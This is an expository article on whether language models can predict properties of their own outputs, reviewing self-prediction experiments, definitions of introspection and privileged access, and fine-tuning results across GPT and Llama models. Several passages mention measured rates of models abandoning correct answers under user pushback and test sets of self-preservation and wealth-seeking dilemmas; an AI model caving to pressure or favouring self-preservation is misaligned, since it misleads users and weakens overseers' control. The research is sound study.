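# Language models predicting properties of their own outputs

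## How a model is asked to predict its own output

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, for example by answering a question or finishing a sentence. Researchers have begun to ask these models what their answer to a prompt would be like, such as whether it would begin with a vowel, whether it would be correct, or whether the model would drop it if the user objected. The model has to reply without writing the answer first. This reply is called a self-prediction, and researchers can check it by running the prompt.

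Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) concede in *Looking Inward* that asking a model to predict its own one-word answer has no practical use, because anyone who wants to know the answer can simply run the model. Prediction could be useful when running the model is hard. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point to long tasks in which a model uses tools and deals with several parties. Such tasks are expensive to build and difficult to measure, so a developer might prefer to ask the model what it would do. Whether the developer should trust the answer depends on how the model arrived at it.

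### Tokens, forward passes and temperature

Software splits text into tokens, rather than letters, before a language model processes it. Tokens are common words or pieces of rarer ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheme that keeps "beautiful" whole and splits "Leiden" in two. The model takes in the sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This computation is called a forward pass. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, the forward pass goes through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has twelve layers.

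After each pass through the network, software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so a hundred-token answer takes a hundred passes. When a model predicts something about a long answer in its next token, it has only one pass to make the prediction, and none of the answer has been written yet.

How the software picks the token depends on a setting called temperature. The network gives each token a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. With scores u and temperature τ, the probability of token i is exp(u_i/τ) divided by the sum of exp(u_j/τ) over all tokens j. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through this calculation for the phrase "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words.

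| Next word | Score | τ = 10 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 |
| that | -0.5 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the software samples from the probabilities unchanged, so the same prompt can yield "all" on one run and "the" on the next. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely token. At "temperature 0", the limit of this process, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt in principle gives the same output every time. This makes forecasts easier to test, because each prompt has only one outcome to predict.

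Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of examples. It changes the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes), so its effects last, whereas examples placed in a prompt affect only that conversation. In self-prediction research, the fine-tuning examples are often questions about the model's own behaviour paired with the correct answers.

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, which gives the model more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how, in 2022, chain of thought raised accuracy on a set of grade-school arithmetic problems from 16% to 47%. In a test of self-prediction, however, a model that may write freely can write out the answer and then describe it instead of predicting it.

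### The hypothetical question

Binder and colleagues first gave a model a prompt on its own, at temperature 0, and recorded its output as the model's object-level behaviour. Then, in a separate conversation, they quoted the same prompt and asked the model to imagine receiving it and to name a property of its reply, such as the second character. They allowed no chain of thought. A prediction was correct if it matched that property of the recorded output.

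The separate conversation matters because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless someone includes it in the new prompt. Some of the hypothetical questions begin "Previously, you were asked the following question", but the model has no record of any previous exchange and can use only the quoted prompt and its weights.

Given only the prompt "Complete this sentence: Near the summits of Mount", the model writes "Fuji". The hypothetical question quotes that prompt and asks for the second character of the response, so the correct answer is "u". Binder and colleagues speculate that the network finds this answer in two steps within a single pass. In this hypothesis, which they call self-simulation, earlier layers arrive at "Fuji", much as they would if the prompt stood alone, and later layers work out the "u". The researchers did not look inside the network to test this.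 If "Fuji" is a single token, the network doesn't process its letters separately, so the second step requires the model to have learned how the word is spelled.

Researchers ask for the second character rather than the whole output because a model could answer "What would your output be?" correctly by ignoring the question and completing the sentence. It would reply "Fuji", and nobody could tell whether it had predicted its output or just produced it. If the question is about the second character, a model that does this gets the answer wrong. Asking for a property forces what Binder and colleagues, on their conference poster, call "an extra computation".

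A different model can still complete the sentence itself, also arrive at "Fuji", and reply "u" when asked about the first model. A single right answer is therefore very weak evidence of self-knowledge.

The same method works at temperature 1, where the model has to predict a distribution of outcomes. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When asked to predict the second letter of that answer, a perfect forecaster says "a" 70% of the time (for "cat" or "bat") and "e" 30% of the time.

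Models without special training declined about half of the hypothetical questions, or replied in the wrong form, for instance with a whole word when the question called for one character. Binder and colleagues counted every such reply as a wrong prediction, so that no model could raise its score by declining. They excluded a prompt only when the model had failed to give a usable answer to the original prompt, since no prediction could then be correct.

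### The score to beat

A forecaster can do well while ignoring the prompt. If 80% of a model's completions of number sequences are even, a forecaster that always predicts "even" will be right 80% of the time. This strategy is the most-common-answer baseline, and Binder and colleagues count a forecaster as failing if it doesn't beat it.

The baseline differs from property to property, so raw accuracy can be misleading. In the example above, 79% on odd-or-even would be uninformative, while 40% on the second character could be impressive because second characters vary much more. Fine-tuning can also change the baseline. If it makes the model's answers more uniform, they become easier to predict, and accuracy rises with no gain in self-knowledge.

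A forecaster that beats the baseline is making some use of the particular prompt, but it is not necessarily using information private to the model, since an outsider can read the prompt too.

### Five kinds of forecast

The narrowest predictions are about a feature of a very short answer. Binder and colleagues asked a model to predict the second character of its answer, whether a number would be even, whether a multiple-choice answer would be one of two named options, and whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two business decisions. The answer can be longer if the feature is at its very start. In one prompt, they asked the model for two more sentences of a story about the ghost of an old beggar. The model's continuation begins with "The", so the first token is enough to determine that the second character is "h".

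Most models, however, could not beat the baseline when asked to predict features of a long answer, such as the name of the main character in a 500-word detective story, the rough number of words in a paragraph on photosynthesis, or whether a film review would be favourable. Binder and colleagues suggest that the network would have to simulate too many tokens in one pass. That explanation is consistent with self-simulation, but it is a guess, and other explanations would also fit the failure.

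A model can also predict whether its answer will be correct. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses two prompts, one that asks a factual question and one that asks the model whether it knows the answer, yes or no. Correctness depends on the world as well as on the model, so a model could reproduce its own answer perfectly in its inner layers and still be unable to tell that the answer is false.

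In a counterfactual prediction, the model predicts whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. For example, it may be asked whether it would change its answer if the user followed up with "Are you sure?", or whether it would have answered differently if the user had not mentioned that a Stanford professor favours option B. To check the prediction, researchers need to run the model with and without the change and compare the results. Because these questions are about what influences the model, they come closer than the others to asking it to explain its behaviour.

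The broadest forecasts concern a behaviour rate, which is how often a model does something over many prompts of one kind. Blandfort and Pawar use nine evaluations, one of which measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. They measure this rate separately for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions. The model then estimates its own rate for each subject.

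Scoring has to change too, because an estimated rate can be nearly right. Blandfort and Pawar mainly use the correlation between estimated and measured rates across conditions (here, the subjects). The correlation is 1 when the two rise and fall together exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. A model that gives the same figure for every subject scores zero, so a constant guess earns no credit, as with the most-common-answer baseline used elsewhere. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, made such a guess, estimating its own rate of giving way at 0% for every subject.

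### From 2022 to 2026

This line of work began with models predicting whether they could answer correctly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1, so that a model could be counted as partly knowing an answer. They noted that the right estimate depends on the model, since different models know different things.

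Tests of whether models could predict other properties of their outputs followed in 2024. Laine and colleagues included such a test in a wider set of questions about what models know about themselves. Several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did somewhat well, according to the summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). That October, Binder and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to predict itself did better than a different model fine-tuned on the same facts about the first model. They took this as evidence of privileged access, which roughly means that a model can use information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks.

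Later results conflict. Song and colleagues found in 2025 that models' judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Critics have also argued that a model can predict any similar model well, and that it predicts itself well because it is most similar to itself. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict that behaviour better than explanations from outside models do, even when the outside models are stronger.

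Two negative results followed later in 2026. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested counterfactual predictions with two small models. After training on the other's behaviour, each model predicted that behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions and asked them to estimate their own behaviour rates. These estimates correlated with the measured rates at only 0.24, compared with 0.28 when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". Van Duijn and colleagues surveyed the field that October and called the evidence for privileged access mixed.

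Some of this conflict may arise because the studies tested different kinds of prediction. The positive result of 2024 concerned mostly one-word answers, and the same researchers found no advantage for self-prediction in forecasting whether a model would give way to "Are you sure?". But this difference cannot explain all of the conflict. *Would this change your answer?* notes that Binder and colleagues found no privileged access in predictions of whether a hint would sway a model's answer, while Li and colleagues, in 2026, found it.

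The evidence has to show where a correct forecast comes from. The model may work out the answer internally and read the property off it, as in the Fuji example. It may have a stored self-model, a compact summary in its weights of its own tendencies, and use it to predict that it tends to give way under pressure without working through any particular conversation. Or it may rely on shared regularities, patterns in prompts and in the behaviour of AI assistants that any capable observer could learn. All three can produce the same "u", so researchers have to compare the model's forecasts with those of other forecasters. How much this comparison shows depends on the evidence the other forecasters receive.

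## What would count as privileged access

### Three routes to a correct forecast

Suppose a model asked to name a mountain correctly predicts that the second character of its answer will be "u". If it used self-simulation, it worked out "Fuji" internally and then extracted the letter. An outside model with different weights might choose another mountain, so if the first model simulates itself, it should predict its own answers better than the outside model does. This advantage should appear only on prompts that the two models would answer differently, and not, for example, when both would name Paris as the capital of France. It should also disappear for most long answers, because a model can't simulate them in one forward pass.

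Self-simulation could also help a model predict whether its answer will be correct. Binder and colleagues suggest that the network may compute probabilities for the possible answers and use them to report a confidence level, such as 80%. Predicting the effect of a hint looks harder, because the network would have to compute the answer with and without the hint.

Some critics think this is too ordinary to call introspection. In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a forum discussion of the 2024 results, one commenter argued that fine-tuning just teaches a model to skip the words "if you got asked this question". On this view, the model then answers "What is the third letter of the next country in this list?", much as it can name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". The researchers agreed that the network may chain two steps like this. They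 replied that any capable model can answer the Clinton question because its training data contain both of the facts it needs, but a second model's training data don't show that the first would continue "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Honduras". The disagreement is more about whether to call the process introspection than about how it works.

A stored self-model would let a model predict properties of an answer without composing any of it. The commenter's example was a model that dislikes violent films and could predict that its review of a slasher film would be negative. Such a self-model could help the model predict properties of long answers and how often it behaves in a certain way, but it would not contain the second character of a particular answer. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that another model with the same observations could learn the same trait. The first model would then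 keep its advantage only where learning the trait takes a large and varied set of examples that is hard to assemble.

If a model predicts its own outputs from regularities that outsiders can also use, it should have no advantage on any kind of question, and a more capable outside predictor should do better than it does. For instance, anyone can easily predict a model that always continues a list by repeating its last item.

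If a model predicts its own outputs better than other models do, that is evidence that shared regularities are not the whole explanation. It does not show whether the model simulates itself or uses a stored self-model. To distinguish these, researchers need to compare short answers with long ones. A tie is even less informative, because both models may work out the answer internally and arrive at the same one.

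### What the outsider is allowed to know

Binder and colleagues define introspection by comparing a model with an outside observer. Model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly when asked and a stronger model, M2, does not, even though M2 has M1's training data and receives the same question. M2 can be fine-tuned on the data or given them in its prompt. The definition excludes some sources of knowledge but doesn't specify how M1 learned the fact. "I am GPT-4o" probably fails, since the developer is likely to have put that information in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" may pass, unless M1's training included a lot of negative feedback on such problems, from which M2 could draw the same conclusion.

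Taken literally, this test is hard to pass, because a model that learned from all of M1's training data could end up almost identical to M1 and could then predict M1 by simulating itself. The experiments used an outsider that was probably weaker, M2, which saw examples of M1's behaviour instead. The researchers assumed that these examples were roughly as good for this purpose as the training data. Binder and colleagues also changed their terms, reporting evidence for "introspection" in the abstract of the 2024 preprint and for "privileged access" in the abstract they published in 2025.

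Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, say that a model introspects when its report about its own workings is accurate and the state or mechanism it describes helped to cause the report. They don't require the model's access to be direct or privileged, meaning unavailable to outsiders. Many philosophers hold that people have direct and privileged access to their own minds, but Comșa and Shanahan follow a rival tradition, in which people understand themselves with the same tools they use on others, for example by rationalising what they have done or imagining what they would do.

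The causal condition still excludes some self-reports. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It was most likely imitating human writers. A model's report of its own temperature setting does meet the condition if the model infers the setting from the style of a sentence it has just written, because the setting affected the style and the style led to the report.

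*Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* objects that the definition needs to specify the causal process, since it is easy to invent processes that should not count. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) describe an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature, shows them the thermometer when they wake, and asks whether they have a fever. A correct answer would have a suitable causal history, but it would hardly be introspection.

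Under Song and colleagues' own definition, a process counts as introspection if it yields information about an AI's internal states more reliably than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Running on slower hardware does not count as using more computation. The third party has no "special knowledge of the situation". The process can make mistakes, as long as the third party's best method within that limit makes more. Song and colleagues chose this test because a self-report that anyone could reproduce is no improvement on an external evaluator.

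Other papers give the outside observer different evidence. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2026) gives a second model M1's inputs and outputs, along with the same resources for training and answering, and requires M1 to explain itself more faithfully than the second model can explain M1. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) says a model has "strict privileged access" to a quantity if the model can access it because its internal states encode it, and an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. The paper compares this to hunger, which a person feels and others have to infer from outward signs. To keep the visible text from revealing the quantity, the researchers had models repeat one fixed sentence while receiving a score computed from their activations, the numbers inside the network.

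The strict definition suits internal states better than forecasts of outputs. An observer who has the recorded output "Fuji" can read its second character, so a forecast of that character could not involve strict privileged access. The definition can cover such forecasts only if the observer is not allowed to see the output.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) defines privileged access as the part of a model's computation that an external model cannot reach. It proposes testing for this by training a different model to predict the first one's responses. This test can fail to match the definition, because the second model could succeed by learning the pattern of responses without reaching the computation.

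In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) define introspection without comparing the model to other models. The model's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it produces token a after text s. For any function f, a model is "f-introspective" if it can directly compute f(π(a|s), s) with high accuracy. For example, if f picks out the second word of the output, the model has to name that word without first writing the output or any reasoning. Self-simulation inside a forward pass therefore counts as introspection. Naphade and colleagues compare the model with other models only afterwards, to check that it is drawing on its own internal states.

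### A representation of one's own state

A model that predicts its own outputs better than an outside observer can may still not have privileged access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state. The description must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The state must influence the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The description must also come from an internal representation of the state as the model's own.

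The last criterion is the hardest to check. If researchers stimulate a network so that it tends to write "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because it is the most likely next word. It is better to ask whether the network notices any unexpected thoughts, since answering "yes" seems to require an extra step of recognition.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even the "yes" can occur without such recognition. They set two conditions. The first is privileged access, by which they mean that the report depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. The second is second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation about the model's own representations. Their counterexample is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation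 passes a threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably, but calling it a representation of tampering explains as little as saying that a bimetallic strip, which bends with heat, represents the temperature.

Self-simulation also falls short of this standard. Singh and colleagues accept that it satisfies privileged access, but the network computes the letter from "Fuji" itself and does not need to represent the fact that "Fuji" is what it would say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* similarly uses "self-modeling" or "self-simulation" for forecasts of one's own behaviour and reserves "introspection" for access to internal states.

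Singh and colleagues have no direct test for second-order computation, and they acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. But they list evidence that would help. Researchers could make the activation large without tampering, or tamper without making it large, and see whether the supposed monitor responds to the tampering or to the size of the activation. It would also help to show that the rest of the network uses the monitor's signal, for instance to hedge an answer.

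*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and which position in the text it names. It interprets these findings as support for metacognition in a functional sense. By Singh and colleagues' standard, components that trigger an accurate report could still implement an elaborate version of the threshold rule.

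### Three cases

The definitions differ most visibly when applied to the same examples. The first column below is about the statement that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6, which Binder and colleagues give as an example of a non-introspective fact.

| Definition | Second digit of 9 × 4 | Sleeper with thermometer | "I was altered" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | No | No, if the question includes the reading | Yes |
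| Comșa and Shanahan | Only as a report on the model's own calculation | Yes, on the short definition | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | No | No | Depends on whether the outsider can read activations |
| Singh and colleagues | No | No | No, though it has privileged access |
| Aoki and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

Suppose someone asks a model for the second digit of the answer it would give to an arithmetic problem. If the network computes 36 and reads off the 6, an internal result has caused an accurate report, so Comșa and Shanahan's definition seems to include this case, even though "6" as a piece of arithmetic does not describe the model. The definition of Naphade and colleagues also seems to include it, but their choice of tasks would exclude it because they use only tasks on which different models give different answers.

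Comșa and Shanahan add that the report should rest on the model's internal activity at the time of the report, but this does little to answer the thermometer objection. It rules out the original example, because the experimenter took the reading earlier, while the subject was asleep. But the example would work just as well if the experimenter took the temperature of someone who was awake.

The same case shows a gap in Binder and colleagues' definition. M2 receives the same question as M1, so it can read a thermometer that appears in the question. But if M1 first writes a sentence and then draws a conclusion from its style, M1 could meet the definition by reading its own output, because M2 never sees that sentence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls the definition "too weak" for this reason.

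The threshold rule passes Binder and colleagues' test because no one could tell from M1's training data whether someone has tampered with this particular run. Under the definition based on the amount of computation, the rule would fail if an outsider could read the activations, because they could apply the same threshold with the same amount of computation, but it would pass if the outsider were limited to text. Song and colleagues also suggest that one might exclude internal states that are too "low level", such as the value of a single neuron. The size of an activation may also be too low level.

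Two of the same researchers have since applied a looser standard for introspection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) added patterns for particular concepts to models' activations and asked whether the models detected an injected thought. They call such detection "a kind of introspection", even though the models usually could not say what the thought was. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B, an open model, reported an injection in 53.9% of usable replies and named the right concept in 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". A mechanism that detects unusual activity without identifying its content would produce these results, and the threshold rule is a very simple example of one.

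### An outsider who can run the prompt

The compute-based definition can rule out self-prediction as privileged access if the outsider may send prompts to the model. To learn the second character in the Fuji example, the outsider sends the original prompt, receives "Fuji", and reads off "u". This takes one forward pass if "Fuji" is a single token, and the prompt is shorter than the hypothetical question, which has to quote it and add a question. At temperature 0, the outsider is also right every time, because researchers use this same output as the answer key. A self-prediction can at best match the outsider's reliability, but the definition requires it to be more reliable.

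On this reading, self-simulation of a short answer does not count as privileged access, however well the model does it. Song and colleagues similarly write in a footnote that even if a model generated text to assess its own temperature setting, a third party could do the same by prompting it. Li also rules out self-simulation followed by observation, because a second model could run the same simulations of M1.

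Yet Song and colleagues end their paper by crediting Binder and colleagues with evidence of privileged self-access. This makes sense only if the third party was the competing model, which had to predict M1's behavior without running M1 on the test prompts. It is reasonable to exclude such queries because an outsider who runs M1 is using M1's weights to get the answer, so a correct answer does not show that the information was available elsewhere. If the self-simulation explanation is right, "Fuji" exists only as an intermediate result in M1's layers while M1 is answering the hypothetical question. To read that result directly, an outsider would need M1's activations and a probe, a small classifier trained to extract information from them.

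The first answer fits the wording of the definition better, since a third party can prompt the model and the footnote treats prompting as a process available to them. But it makes the definition a poor guide to where a forecast comes from. If the model works out "Fuji" by itself and a different model cannot, that difference needs explaining even if someone else could have run the prompt. The fair comparison here is with an outsider who has seen plenty of the model's behaviour but cannot run it on the test prompt. Singh and colleagues note that access can be privileged relative to an observer who sees only a single conversation but not relative to an observer who can sample the model's choices. A claim of privileged access is therefore incomplete without a specified observer.

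Self-simulation might seem to save computation when a model forecasts its outputs at temperature 1. If the model might name a cat, a bear or a bat, an outsider sees only one answer per query, whereas a model that could state the whole distribution at once would provide more information for about the same amount of computation. A commenter in the forum discussion compared this to a black box that produces random whole numbers. Anyone can estimate how often each final digit occurs by running the box many times, but stating the frequencies without doing so requires knowing something about the box.

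However, Binder and colleagues did not achieve this saving in their experiments. They sampled the hypothetical question 20 times to measure the predicted distribution, as often as they sampled the original prompt. An outsider who can see token probabilities could also get the distribution for a one-token answer from a single pass.

Self-prediction is more likely to beat an outsider using the same amount of computation when the behaviour takes a lot of computation to run. A one-token forecast about a 500-word story takes one forward pass, while writing the story takes several hundred. The difference is larger for behaviour rates. A model can estimate how often it gives way on each of the 57 MMLU subjects with 57 short answers, whereas measuring those rates in full takes thousands of conversations. An outsider limited to 57 replies could test at most one conversation per subject, which is far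 too few to estimate a rate.

Self-simulation is also least plausible for these forecasts, so a model that passed would probably be using a stored self-model. It would still have to beat an outsider who guesses from shared regularities without running anything, a method that takes no more computation than the model's own estimate.

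## Training models to predict themselves and each other

In their 2024 experiments, Binder and colleagues gave the outside observer plenty of evidence about a model's behaviour but did not let it run the model on the test prompts. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Without training for it, the models did badly at self-prediction, so the researchers first trained each one on questions about itself.

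### Training a model on its own answers

The researchers built the training examples from the model's own answers at temperature 0. For example, if the model continued the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo", they quoted the prompt in a hypothetical question, asked for the second character of the response, and supplied "o" as the correct reply, without including the word "Togo". They trained each model for one pass over about 30,000 such examples.

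The training examples used six sets of prompts: sentences from Wikipedia to complete, lists of countries and lists of colours to continue, multiple-choice science questions, and two sets of dilemmas about wealth and power. The researchers tested the models on six held-out sets: sentences from stories, lists of animals, lists of English words, MMLU questions, and two sets of dilemmas about short-term gain and self-preservation. The properties were the same in training and testing, so the test measures whether the skill carries over to new prompts but not to new properties. For example, a model trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions had to predict the second character of the next animal it would name.

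On the held-out prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%.

Some of this gain is unrelated to self-knowledge, because untrained models lost about half of the questions by declining or using the wrong format, while trained models nearly always complied. A model that answers only half the questions and scores 33% overall is right on about two-thirds of those it answers. In the forum discussion of the paper, the researchers agreed that format compliance is a big confounder. The comparison between trained models below does not have this problem.

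Binder and colleagues also break the results down by property. The averages in the last row include some properties that the table leaves out.

| Property | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama 70B before | Llama 70B after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 67.3% | 3.5% | 45.6% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
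| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 47.6% | 16.0% | 32.3% |
| Even or odd | 40.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% | 63.2% | 60.4% | 45.9% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% | 42.0% | 73.9% |
| Ethical stance | 78.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 72.7% | 38.7% | 62.1% |
| Among named options | 77.5% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.3% | 71.1% | 86.6% |
| Average | 33.7% | 51.9% | 27.9% | 49.7% | 18.5% | 37.9% |

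The baseline for these scores is the score from always giving the most common answer, which the researchers calculated separately for each model, set of prompts and property. Before training, only GPT-4o beat it on average, and only slightly. After training, GPT-4o beat it on some properties but not on others, such as the third word.

The charts mark the baselines without giving their values, but when a question has two possible answers, always guessing the more common one is right at least half the time. GPT-3.5's 45.9% on even or odd is therefore below the baseline, and training lowered its accuracy. GPT-4o's 60.7% on the same question is at most eleven points above the baseline. The baseline is probably higher for the vowel question, because most English words start with a consonant. Predicting the second character is a better test, since it can take many values and a constant guess should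 do much worse.

The first-word scores are harder to interpret. If the prompt asks for the next animal in a list, the first word of the answer is usually the whole answer, so the model can predict it by continuing the list. Questions about properties are meant to prevent this shortcut.

Accuracy also falls with position in the answer. In a separate breakdown, trained GPT-4o predicted the first word correctly 61.6% of the time, the second 15.1% and the third 8.6%. For characters, it was correct 58.4%, 49.3% and 38.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suspect that later words and characters are harder to self-simulate. Later words may also vary more, which would make them harder for any forecaster to predict.

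Llama 70B correctly predicted its first word 67.3% of the time but its first character only 63.7% of the time, even though the first word determines the first character. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 show the same pattern, while GPT-4 shows the reverse. If the two questions covered the same prompts, Llama 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 could sometimes predict the word but failed to identify its first character.

### Training a second model on the first

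A model trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour may predict itself using only what it learned from them. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a different model on examples of the first model's behaviour.

Fine-tuning a model to predict itself slightly changes its answers to ordinary prompts, which complicates the comparison. The researchers therefore first trained Llama to predict the original Llama's answers, then collected new answers from this self-trained Llama and trained GPT-4o to predict those. In the test, both models had to predict the self-trained Llama. This should help GPT-4o a little, because it was trained on the same behaviour it was tested on, while Llama was trained on the original Llama's slightly different behaviour. Both models received the same number and mix of examples.

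Llama still predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, at 48.5% against 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did, at 49.4% against 36.6%. The first comparison alone could just reflect Llama being better at such questions, but in that case Llama should also have predicted GPT-4o better than GPT-4o predicted itself.

GPT-3.5 was the exception, with a statistically significant but very small advantage of 0.8 percentage points over the models trained to predict it. It had no advantage on new prompts from the six training sets, and the researchers suggest that stronger models may predict it better than it predicts itself. They suspect that GPT-3.5 is too weak to work out an answer and then a property of that answer in one pass. In the forum discussion, they added that it can reproduce its own answers fairly well but has trouble extracting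 the property, which is consistent with a model that simulates itself but does the second step poorly.

Perhaps the outsider just needed more examples. The researchers trained GPT-4o on increasing amounts of data about Llama 70B and about GPT-4.

| Training examples | GPT-4o predicting Llama 70B | GPT-4o predicting GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.8% | 34.0% |
| 5,000 | 34.7% | 34.2% |
| 10,000 | 35.2% | 35.2% |
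| 20,000 | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| 30,000 | 35.1% | 36.2% |
| Target predicting itself | 48.5% | 49.6% |

GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levels off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples, and most of what it learned about either model came from the first few thousand. More examples of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. The gap for Llama is about 13 points on these figures, smaller than the 17 in the main comparison but still large.

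A forum commenter noticed that the questions used "you" even when they asked one model about another. GPT-4o had to learn that "your response" meant Llama's response, which might have made the task harder. The researchers replied that tens of thousands of training examples should overcome this, but that they had not tested it. For the version published in 2025, Binder and colleagues replaced "you" with "another model" and again trained GPT-4o to predict GPT-4. Its accuracy went from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy. The wording therefore doesn't explain the gap for that pair of models, and there is little reason to expect a different result for the others.

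Simple rules, such as repeating the last item in a list, don't explain the gap either, because GPT-4o could learn them from the examples. Training may have made Llama's answers more uniform, but that doesn't matter for this comparison because uniform answers are easier for both models to predict.

The researchers argue less convincingly against another possibility, that each model already knew more about itself before training than the outsider did. They reply that untrained models predicted themselves poorly, so the models can't have had much prior self-knowledge. But those models failed partly because they would not answer. In the forum discussion, the researchers also said that self-prediction, too, had levelled off with more data in earlier, unreported tests, and suggested that training may bring out an existing ability. If it does, a low score before training is weak evidence about what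 the model already contained.

Another commenter found the scores suspicious because a model with real access to itself should soon learn that the right answer always matches what it would have said, and then score close to 100%. The researchers replied that the model also has to work out the property of that answer in the same forward pass, which is not trivial, and that OpenAI's models do not always give the same output at temperature 0, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes be wrong. These are fair explanations of why a model with some access to itself could score around 50%, but they are not evidence that it has any.

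### Does every model simply resemble itself most?

The most serious objection in the forum discussion was an analogy with statistics. If someone splits a dataset at random into two halves and fits both a linear regression and a logistic regression to each half, the two linear models will probably resemble each other more than either resembles a logistic model, but nobody would conclude from this that linear regression is introspective. Similarly, a language model may predict its own answers best because it processes a prompt in much the same way whether or not a hypothetical question surrounds it.

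The researchers replied that the result was not inevitable. Without training, GPT-3.5 predicted itself less well than Llama 70B predicted it, and GPT-4 predicted itself only a little better than other models predicted it. They accepted that similar processes may produce both the ordinary answer and the prediction, as self-simulation implies.

This reply doesn't remove the objection, because the untrained models often failed to do the task at all. Their results are therefore weak evidence about what happens once a model has learned it. A skeptic can say that training teaches the model to treat the hypothetical question as a rephrasing of the original, and that the model then predicts correctly because the two questions are similar.

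Binder and colleagues published a chart that helps to judge this. It compares the predictions of every model in the study, trained and untrained, with the behaviour of every other model, averaged over all tasks and properties. Readers can compare the predictions of the nine models that had learned to predict another model with both their target's answers and their own answers after training.

| Model making the predictions | Target it trained on | Match to its own answers | Match to the target's answers |
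|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Llama 70B | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | 46% | 37% |
| Llama 70B | GPT-4o | 45% | 37% |
| Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 53% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 43% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 41% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 70B | 38% | 30% |

All nine models predict their own answers better than those of the model they were trained on. After training on 30,000 examples of Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o still mostly predicted its own. Llama's predictions matched its own answers 48% of the time after training on GPT-3.5's behaviour and 49% after training on its own, so the two sets of examples were about equally useful for self-prediction. The comparison is imperfect, because each round of training changes the model's answers and some models may have become easier to predict than others. But the pattern is what one would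 expect if the training mainly taught models to work out an answer and extract a property from it, and each model used its own answer.

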